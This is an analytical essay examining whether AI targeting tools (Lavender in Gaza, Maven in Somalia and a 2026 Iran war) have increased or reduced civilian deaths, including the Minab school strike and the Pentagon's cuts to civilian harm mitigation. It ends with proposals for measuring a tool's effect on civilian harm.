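Gaza's health ministry had counted about 45,000 dead by December 2024, more than half of them women and children. Roughly a third of the deaths had occurred in the first two months. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and the share of women and children is not a measure of the civilian share, since many of the men were civilians too.

Estimating the civilian share therefore requires a count of dead fighters. In November 2023 the Israeli army believed it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants, according to +972 Magazine, while officials in Gaza reported 14,800 deaths. These figures imply that 80 to 93 percent of the recorded dead were not militants. *Data, Decisions, and Death*, an Arab Reform Initiative essay, gives a later figure in the same range. It cites Israel's own military data as indicating that 83 percent of the people Israeli forces had killed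 in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians.

The essay does not give the counts behind the percentage, which depends heavily on how complete the list of fighters was. An 83 percent civilian share means that 17 of every 100 dead were fighters. If the military had missed one dead fighter for each one it identified, and the missing men were already in the total as presumed civilians, the civilian share would fall to 66 percent. Including unrecorded civilian deaths would raise it. Hazem Malaka said that most of his relatives were never officially counted because their bodies remained under the rubble of the house. Some dead fighters are probably missing from the totals too, buried in collapsed tunnels.

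Israel objects mainly to the ministry's figures. The IDF told the Post that Hamas controls the ministry and that its data are "replete with inconsistencies and false determinations". That could affect the total, but it is a weaker objection to a count of fighters that came from the military's own records. +972 Magazine reports that the Israeli army itself relied almost exclusively on the ministry's data. Israel's other main argument is that Hamas causes civilian deaths by operating from homes, hospitals and schools. +972 Magazine's sources agreed that Hamas did this, but said that many of the strikes they worked on hit suspected militants at home with their families, where no military activity was taking place.

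These percentages include deaths from tank fire, ground combat and air strikes on targets that analysts had chosen years earlier, so they are not specific to AI. Because they cover the whole war, they also cannot show whether any particular attack was disproportionate.

### What the software can and cannot explain

Several causes of the high death toll did not depend on AI. Commanders chose the limit of 20, made warning shots on roofs optional, and counted lookouts and money changers as targets. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 percent of the munitions dropped in the first two weeks. By the IDF's figures, about half the targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. The occupancy model was a multiplication that an officer could have done on paper.

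Two Israeli attacks on the same man come close to a controlled comparison. In August 2014 Israel attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, after two phone calls to neighbours and a warning shot on the roof. Everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it dropped a one-ton bomb on his siblings' home without warning, killing him and 20 members of his family. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so it hardly needed Lavender to identify him, and the main change between the two attacks was in the rules.

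The dates also limit what can be attributed to Lavender. After two weeks of bombing, roughly when the army reportedly approved sweeping use of the lists, officials in Gaza had counted the bodies of 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. Lavender was already an auxiliary tool by then, and Gospel was in use, so software may have contributed to some of those deaths, but the later decision to skip independent checks cannot have caused them. +972 Magazine's sources disagree about what came next. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which would mean it ended just as the approval began. Another said the army added tens of thousands of Lavender's names to the tracking software a few weeks later.

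AI probably mattered most by increasing the supply of targets. In 2014 and 2021, the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value within a few weeks. In 2023 it used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, and officers were under intense pressure to propose new ones, some with a daily quota. One of +972 Magazine's sources added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Without software, analysts could hardly have located low-ranking fighters at that pace, and a permissive casualty limit would have applied to far fewer homes. Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the +972 investigations, argues that AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign. The IDF says the tools "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led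 process more accurate.

Neither side can prove its claim from public evidence, because nobody knows what Israel would have done without the tools once its old target list ran out. It might have bombed less, or it might have struck more high-rises and whole neighbourhoods with less intelligence about who was there. A better answer would require a record of each strike showing whether software or an analyst nominated the target, the threshold and casualty limit in force, the estimated number of occupants and the number who died. The number of deaths would often be missing because the army had stopped counting them for strikes on junior targets.

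## What has happened in the US military since it cut civilian protection staff?

The Israeli army reportedly stopped checking how many people died in many of its strikes on Gaza. The United States spent 2022 to 2024 building an organisation to prevent and record civilian deaths, then dismantled most of it in 2025. In February 2026 it went to war with Iran, using AI-supported software to help plan nearly all its strikes. On the first day, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a girls' school. The school had apparently been mislabelled in the target database for years before the cuts, but critics of the Pentagon blame the cuts for the strike, and they may be partly right.

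### What the Pentagon built

In January 2022, Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which he released that August. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, has published a detailed account of what happened to the plan.

A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 made the plan standing policy, assigning responsibilities and setting procedures. Congress had also required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Army set it up to give the military's commands expert help, so that each would not need its own specialists. According to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the Center had 40 civilians, troops and contractors in January 2025. It had trained 212 people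 from the commands, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government.

Several parts of the programme dealt with known causes of civilian deaths. The Army restarted a course for "red teams", whose members challenge the assumptions behind a plan, partly to catch mistaken targets. The command in charge of special operations missions required training on cognitive bias before deployment. A new database would have given every command the same form for recording civilian harm and one place to store the results. The Joint Staff had to standardise the words staff use for levels of certainty, although the Inspector General doubted that its work met the plan's intent.

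Progress was slow. The steering committee took until December 2024 to name the offices responsible for each action, and some entries just read "combatant commands". Officials in 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. Still, in February 2025 the Inspector General thought only ten of the 133 actions were at risk of missing the deadline.

That month, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth options for eliminating or greatly reducing the Center. The Army also proposed abolishing the plan and the instruction.

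| Part of the programme | Early 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The plan's 11 objectives | Seven mostly complete, four partly | None fully complete by the deadline |
| Steering committee | Seven meetings since December 2022 | No further meetings by September 2025 |
| Harm records database | Three of five test versions finished, launch due in October | The Army stopped paying for it |
| Red-team course | Running since 2023 | The Army stopped paying the instructors |
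| Commands' own policies | Drafts at five of ten commands | Indo-Pacific Command finished its policy, but some others waited |
| Center of Excellence | 40 staff | Nine staff by the end of the year |

By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal, but many officials acted as if he had approved them, and the programme mostly stopped. One command had given up most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command said it did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. If Hegseth had openly abolished the programme, Congress would have had an order to examine, as it would if the casualty cut-off were raised.

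Crow and Warren, two Democrats in Congress, cite press reports that the Pentagon has dismantled around 90 percent of the mission, though it is unclear what that percentage measures. The Center's staff fell by 78 percent, and two defense officials told Turse the Center still had nine people in July 2026.

### The law and the Pentagon's reasons

Two federal laws still apply. One requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties that includes a public way to report them, regular contact with outside organisations and a system for learning from past incidents. The other requires the defense secretary to operate the Center. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the second law.

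In a House hearing a year later, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* also treats the Inspector General's findings as proof of a violation, though the Inspector General wrote only that the department "may not comply" with its policy. With nine people, the Pentagon can probably argue that the Center exists. It is much harder to argue that they can do everything the law assigns to the Center, because the cancelled database was supposed to serve three of its nine legal purposes.

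The Pentagon's replies to the Inspector General did little to explain the cuts. The under secretary for policy said that reviews of the Center and the policy were under way, and did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff's vice director said the department was still meeting its legal requirements. The Inspector General replied that the vice director had supplied no additional evidence.

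Officials defended a related change, the looser strike rules of 2025, by complaining that the previous administration had interfered too much in approvals. That complaint may justify removing steps before a strike, but it gives little reason to cancel a database of what happened afterwards.

Wes Bryant, the former special operations controller who defended Talon Anvil's use of the self-defence rule, was the Center's chief of harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out in 2025. He told Turse that the Pentagon kept a remnant of the programme mainly so it could claim to follow the law, and he called the Inspector General's report a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). Bryant has an obvious grievance, but he is not a habitual critic of air strikes. His account also fits the two current officials' statement to Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the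 school strike.

### An AI assistant for nine people

As its staff shrank, the Center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Turse learned this from an internal Pentagon report shared with The Intercept. The Pentagon has not released the report, so outsiders cannot check how accurate the assistant is, which records it uses or how much the staff rely on it.

With nine people instead of 40, each would have to do about 4.4 times as much work to maintain the Center's earlier output. Software could plausibly make that possible for some tasks, such as translating witness statements, finding the strike that matches a reported place and date, or drafting a summary for a person to correct. Matching reports to strikes caused problems in the war against ISIS.

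Speed would help much less with deciding whether a report of civilian deaths is true. If the assistant relied on aerial video, which often misses people inside buildings, it would help the Center dismiss true reports faster. The assistant could not replace site visits and interviews with survivors, which were already rare before the cuts.

The loss of the database also makes the assistant harder to check, because the database would have been a natural place to collect past cases with reliable answers. The database that Turse says the Center "scrapped" was probably the system that the Army stopped funding before its launch, not an existing archive.

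In May 2026, on the day the Inspector General's report came out, the top US commander for the Iran war said that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The database could have helped, as The Intercept pointed out, but only by storing evidence that someone else had to collect. The commander's claim was also too strong. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, and AP reporters reconstructed the attack from video, public records and interviews.

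### Maven in the Iran war

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was expanding its use of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Staff can also use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

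In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding and spread its use across the military. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and credits both facts to a Reuters report of 20 March about a Pentagon memo.

The date is consistent with the memo but not with the number of strikes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month, which would be late March. The 13,500 figure may come from a later report, or the two totals may count different things, since one target can need several strikes and O'Connor's total may include Israeli attacks. The general scale seems right. The claim about Maven is less specific than the account in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major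 Role in the War on Iran*, which cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Staff do most of their planning on Maven, so "supported" could mean that a model proposed the target, or that an officer found the target in an old file and used Maven to assign an aircraft. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets hit, but the similar totals do not show whether the targets were the same or how many of Claude's suggestions people rejected. Reuters reported early in the war that Palantir had to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven.

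A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared files well before the war. Over the first month, the pace was still above 400 targets a day, about the same as Israel's in the first five weeks in Gaza.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He argued that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, commanders were under institutional pressure to produce targets quickly before anyone had shown that more targets would win the war.

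### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base, but a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that satellite images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls. The school also had its own website.

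On the morning of 28 February 2026, three missiles hit the compound in quick succession. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

Counts of the dead range from about 155 to 182. Just Security reports at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents killed. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Reports have probably used the same figure of 168 for both the total and the number of children, so the number of children is less certain than the total.

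Named American officials have confirmed very little. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, described the investigation as "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might "possibly" explain the strike, but he also suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

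The US was nevertheless almost certainly responsible for the strike. Reuters, the Times, The Washington Post and CNN all cite unnamed officials who describe an internal finding that US forces probably carried it out, and the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile.

Cooper's description of the site is misleading even if a missile base did surround the school on several sides, because a school does not become a lawful target by being next to one. If planners had known about the pupils and wanted to hit the base, they would have had to estimate the harm to the school and consider a smaller weapon or a strike outside school hours. Nobody seems to have done this, because they believed the school was part of the base.

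### How the school stayed on the target list

Officials' leaked accounts of the cause describe several failures that could all have happened. CENTCOM officers created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency's "target coding" still labelled the school as a military building. Imagery no more than 90 days old, the limit for collateral damage estimates, would have shown the sports field.

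An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes a note that others missed and computer systems that did not share information. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) instead asks why the analyst's concerns "were ignored", and why the school stayed on the target list after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed. The difference matters because better software might deliver a lost note to the right person, but would not help if that person had read it and done nothing.

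In the most serious allegation, three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings, received in target databases just before the war, that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and included instructions to verify old intelligence again (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

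No named official has confirmed this, and the sources may have their own reasons for blaming commanders. Semafor suggested in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. If the sources are right, an alert about the age of the intelligence would have given them another reason.

Checking the old files might not have taken long. If, for example, 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried an alert and an analyst needed two hours to look at recent images of each one, the checks would have taken 600 hours, or one week for 15 analysts. The real numbers could be much higher, and some old targets would need more than a look at a photograph. But the United States and Israel started this war, so American commanders had more control over the timetable than troops under fire do.

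Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong on the reported facts, because the images existed, the school was public, and the software apparently indicated that another check was needed. A precaution that required a tool nobody had built, or information nobody could get, would not have been feasible.

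### The investigation

The military normally examines the results of a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged, and staff finished them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, DIA analysts study all the relevant images and intelligence to build a fuller account of what happened. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered that stage by early July.

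A general from outside CENTCOM led a separate investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, which CENTCOM then kept. A US official told Cohen that the investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The official also said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Another of Cohen's sources insisted that both reviews could have gone ahead together.

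The reason given for the delay is plausible, but it does not explain why CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. Officers still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information to look for the same mistake in other files.

In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting Trump. The administration later fired the agency's director. One source told Cohen that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat. That is one person's account of other people's motives, but analysts would hardly have needed an explicit order to understand the risk of carrying out a thorough review.

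In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December.

### Did AI choose the school?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. If Maven supported almost all the strikes, staff probably used it at some point in planning this one, but that would not show whether any model recommended the building.

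Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. According to Futurism, the New York Times reported at about the same time that investigators were still examining whether AI models or other data programs were at fault. The Washington Post (2026) found that the error was probably in the intelligence about the target's location.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a model that ranks buildings by military value received a file describing the school as part of a naval base, it could rank the school highly without malfunctioning. The mistake would have come from the person who entered the label a decade earlier, but the model would still have helped put the school at the top of a list, where busy officers would act on it. To settle the question, investigators would need Maven's logs for this target, showing who or what nominated it, which data the system displayed and who dismissed any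 alert.

If CNN's sources are right, the best-documented thing software did at Minab was give a correct warning. Nobody has established that the platform with the alerts was Maven, or that AI generated them, since a simple date check could have produced them. In either case, the people in charge overrode the warning because they were in a hurry. This differs from automation bias, the excessive trust in software that critics of AI targeting usually fear, and training officers to be more sceptical of software would not have prevented it.

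On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike partly supports this view, because people approved it and their approval did not stop the error. It is weaker evidence that the AI was too fast for them, because the stale record was years old and commanders reportedly chose to skip the check.

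### Would the lost staff have made a difference?

Within weeks of the school strike, Democratic senators linked it to staff cuts at both CENTCOM and the Center, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The timing makes a connection seem plausible, since the programme was designed partly to catch mistaken targets and the Army had stopped paying the instructors who taught people to do so.

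But the record had already been wrong for years when the Center had 40 staff, and nobody there seems to have caught it. A team of that size could not have examined every target in Iran, and it would have had no power to stop commanders who were willing to bypass an alert in their own database. Red teams at CENTCOM might have had a better chance of finding the mistake, because they would have been closer to the planning and could have asked how old the intelligence was for the whole target list. So the cuts probably removed one chance to find it, but nobody can say how good that chance was.

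The cuts more clearly affected what happened after the strike. The Center exists partly to help the military learn from cases like Minab, but its remaining staff may not investigate this one.

### The count for 2025

The Pentagon counted 153 civilian deaths in 2025, according to CBS News. That is not especially low for an official count, since the military counted 129 in Afghanistan and Syria combined in 2019. No outside total for 2025 seems to cover the same operations, and estimating one from the 2019 gap between outside and official counts would be guesswork because the wars were different.

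The cuts make the official count of civilian deaths harder to interpret. If American strikes killed 400 civilians in each of two years, and staff identified half of the deaths in the first year and a quarter in the second, the official count would fall from 200 to 100 even though the same number of civilians had died. Ten Democratic lawmakers raised a similar concern in a letter that The Intercept described in August, after the Inspector General had found the civilian protection programme largely inactive.

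The 2025 total also covers only the year before the Iran war. By most estimates, the Minab strike alone killed more civilians than the Pentagon acknowledged killing in all of 2025.

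## Has AI targeting reduced civilian harm?

Supporters of AI targeting argue that software can protect civilians by detecting people whom analysts miss. They can cite a few promising cases, but no published study has shown that an AI tool reduced civilian harm over a whole campaign. Airwars found that recorded civilian deaths in Somalia rose after the US military introduced Maven there. The rules for strikes had changed earlier the same year, so the software may have contributed little to the rise.

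### How AI might protect civilians

Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski made the most detailed case for protective AI in a 2022 report for CNA. They started from the causes of past harm and looked for narrow tasks software could do. A 2023 follow-up, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, lists 12 ways civilians come to harm and argues that AI could at least partly address all of them.

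| Proposed use | Has a military used it? | Has anyone measured the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the crew when someone enters the target area | Maven detects people and vehicles in drone video | Only in single cases |
| Recognise a red cross or red crescent | Australia had run field experiments by 2022 | The experiments found it useful, but there are no wartime results |
| Compare new images with those behind the casualty estimate | No standard tool existed in 2022 | No |
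| Warn that the crew is now following a different vehicle | Only a proposal in 2022 | No |
| Map where civilians live and move | Some Israeli units combined phone data with image recognition in Gaza | No public results |

Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire, so they can miss civilians who wander into the target area. Software could continue to monitor the area for civilians, but it would need a wider view than the operator's.

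Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Project Maven, described a promising case in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). A farmer was walking across a field that American forces were about to hit. People took about 40 seconds to notice him and called off the strike just in time. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, Maven found the man in less than a second when staff later tested it on the same video. In another strike, a 40-second delay could easily kill a civilian. But this is only one clip, and it favors the software in the comparison because people had nearly failed on it.

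Neither account gives a rate of false alarms. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that early Maven models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, and that more than half of their detections were wrong. More errors are acceptable in a warning about a possible civilian than in a tool that proposes targets, because a false alarm may cause a delay of only a few seconds. But operators will ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, and Manson says some of them stopped using the software.

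The other uses have limits too. Military sensors often work in infrared, where a red cross is hard to see, and software that analyses the same images would have the same problem. Comparing old and new images might have revealed the school in Minab, but commanders in that case reportedly bypassed a warning that their intelligence was out of date.

Lewis and Ilachinski also considered the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. American forces believed they were following a suicide bomber, but the driver was an aid worker. An alert might have drawn attention to the family in the courtyard, and a map of civilian sites might have shown that one of the driver's stops that day was a humanitarian organisation's office. A member of the Maven team went further and claimed that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. That seems too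 confident, because staff had already found the car and misunderstood what the driver was doing, and a better object detector would not necessarily have corrected that. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites an Air Force finding that the lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake.

In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to acquire tools for their value in protecting civilians. Even sensible protective measures need testing. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. CNA's analysis found that the change increased civilian harm overall, because soldiers lost one of their few ways to warn approaching drivers.

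### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the US military brought Maven to Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were helping to fight the jihadist group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, examined what happened next. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reproduces the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

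| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

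The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with just over 30 of the 153 later ones. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they are equally poor evidence that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that measuring AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

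The biggest complication is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Even without Maven, both changes could have increased the number of strikes, and the looser standard could have made each strike more dangerous to civilians.

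The looser rules already applied for about nine months of the period before Maven. Airwars could compare only those months with the two years that followed. This would remove much of the effect of the rule change, though nine months may contain too few strikes for a reliable answer.

Forces that had Maven also did not always use it. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, for example when it spotted someone hiding in bushes during a raid. Some strikes in the later period must therefore have taken place without it.

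The death counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only declared or likely American actions with at least fair evidence. The Maven comparison uses a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, so it probably includes weaker reports. That would distort the comparison if the share of weak reports changed between the two periods, perhaps because journalists began paying more attention to Somalia.

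Official figures are no substitute. The same archived page shows that the United States had acknowledged only five civilian deaths. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) tracked 14 allegations of civilian harm in 2018 and judged two credible, but did not publish those findings at the time. The Intercept (2019) reported that AFRICOM may also have counted every military-age man killed in a strike as a combatant.

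In 2025, AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). It carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, nearly twice the previous record of 63, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in north-western Syria. Most of their surveillance covered the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old man named Barakat was travelling home from work at an olive press with two friends.

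Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike on the van killed both of Barakat's friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

Shabibi identifies the van as the vehicle that Maven detected, which is plausible but not certain. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, described the van as "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent" (NPR 2020), so there may have been other vehicles nearby.

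The US military rejected Barakat's claim. Its 14-page review concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, as Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports. But the redacted file that NPR (2023) obtained by suing the Pentagon does little to support this conclusion. American forces fired warning shots only seconds before the air strikes, leaving the driver almost no time to stop or turn. The only evidence the Pentagon gave that the men were combatants was the troops' split-second assessment in the dark.

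The pilot fired again as the men fled, because he thought he had seen explosions from the van that might indicate weapons. The Pentagon could not confirm what had caused them. Lewis told NPR (2023) that he would call the strike a misidentification. CENTCOM opened a second review and said in 2024 that it was nearly finished (NPR, 2024), but never released the results.

If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected the van as a vehicle, and a normal accuracy test would count this as a success. People then mistakenly decided that the van was hostile, a decision they might never have made if nobody had noticed the van.

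Noticing an extra person was a reason to hold fire at the farmer's field, but it led to an attack at Barisha. Better detection protects civilians only if the people who receive the alert have time to find out who is there and are required to do so.

### When strikes become cheaper

A tool can make each strike safer and still increase the number of civilians killed, because the total depends on two things:

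**Total civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike**

In Somalia, the number of strikes rose by 139 percent between the two periods, so the average strike would have had to become 58 percent less deadly to keep the total at 25 deaths. Nobody knows how many of the extra strikes Maven made possible, but it was partly meant to increase the supply of targets.

AI has reduced the number of people needed to select targets. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who led the Pentagon's agency for satellite imagery and mapping, said that a team of 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His comparison, reported in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), concerned targeting performance, not civilian harm. Kraus accepts that AI can save lives by spotting civilians but warns that efficient targeting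 may encourage commanders to strike more often. Dorsey also thinks some tools may help prevent violations of the law, but fears that the speed and scale of AI targeting will increase harm.

The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a tool appears to protect civilians. In a hypothetical example, a military introduces one of two tools. The first rules out strikes on 40 buildings that hold no enemy and few civilians. The second makes strikes so easy that commanders act on much weaker leads.

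| | Before | With better checking | With cheaper strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Military targets destroyed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Civilian deaths | 50 | 36 | 120 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Deaths per target destroyed | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.20 |

The first tool saves 14 lives, but deaths per strike rise because the strikes it prevents were less deadly than average. The second tool reduces deaths per strike but more than doubles total deaths and increases civilian deaths per target destroyed. If a defence ministry published only deaths per strike, the second tool would look safer than the first, even though it does more harm.

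### Separating the tool from the rules

The cleanest test would introduce a tool at different sites on different dates, preferably chosen at random, while the rules stayed the same. Researchers would then compare the change at sites that had received the tool with the change at sites still waiting for it:

**Effect of the tool = change at sites with it − change at sites without it**

Suppose monthly civilian deaths rise from 20 to 24 at sites with the tool, and from 20 to 30 at similar sites without it. A before-and-after comparison at the sites with the tool would suggest that it caused four more deaths a month, while a comparison with the other sites would suggest that it prevented six. Maven could have had an effect like this in Somalia, or the opposite one, without Airwars detecting it, because Airwars had no comparable group of strikes without Maven.

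The Pentagon had an opportunity for such a study in 2018. Maven spread to more than 60 sites that year, according to Kraus, so some units had it while others did not. A similar study of the Iran war would be harder because staff reportedly used Maven for almost every strike, leaving few strikes without it for comparison.

A useful study would also need many strikes. If 20 percent of strikes normally harm civilians, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the tool and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent. To detect a fall to 10 percent, they would need about 200 in each group. Both numbers would be higher if strikes by the same unit tended to have similar outcomes.

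Death totals are even noisier, because a few strikes can account for most of the deaths. The United States has accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Researchers should therefore record how many strikes harmed civilians as well as how many civilians died.

Keeping the rules constant would isolate the software's effect, but a military may loosen its rules after buying the software. If commanders do so because they trust the software, the resulting deaths are partly a consequence of introducing it. Researchers could measure this effect by letting some sites adjust their rules and recording every change.

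Re-examining past strikes would be quicker and would put nobody at risk. Researchers could take a random sample of strikes with reliable ground investigations, including strikes that harmed nobody, and give analysts only the video and intelligence available before each strike. No analyst would know the outcomes, and half would use the tool. The results would show how many civilians each group found, how many false alarms it raised and which strikes it would have stopped.

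The test with the farmer was a small version of this that used one video and gave no false-alarm rate. A proper test would also have to exclude training footage, which could be a problem in Somalia because developers trained Maven's first models on drone video recorded there. Re-examination also could not show whether the tool leads commanders to order more strikes.

For either study, researchers would need a record of each proposed strike, including those that commanders rejected. It would have to cover:

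- whether staff used the tool, which version they had and what it detected;
- the rules and casualty cut-off in force;
- the original casualty estimate and the final decision;
- the number of civilians harmed, preferably counted by investigators who did not know whether staff had used AI.

Outsiders would struggle even to find out what the rules were. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a critic named Castner complains that AFRICOM now classifies policies on targeting and civilian protection that were public only a few years earlier.

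The US military may not record which strikes used AI. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was no indication that staff had used AI in targeting him, then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the technology officer had described.

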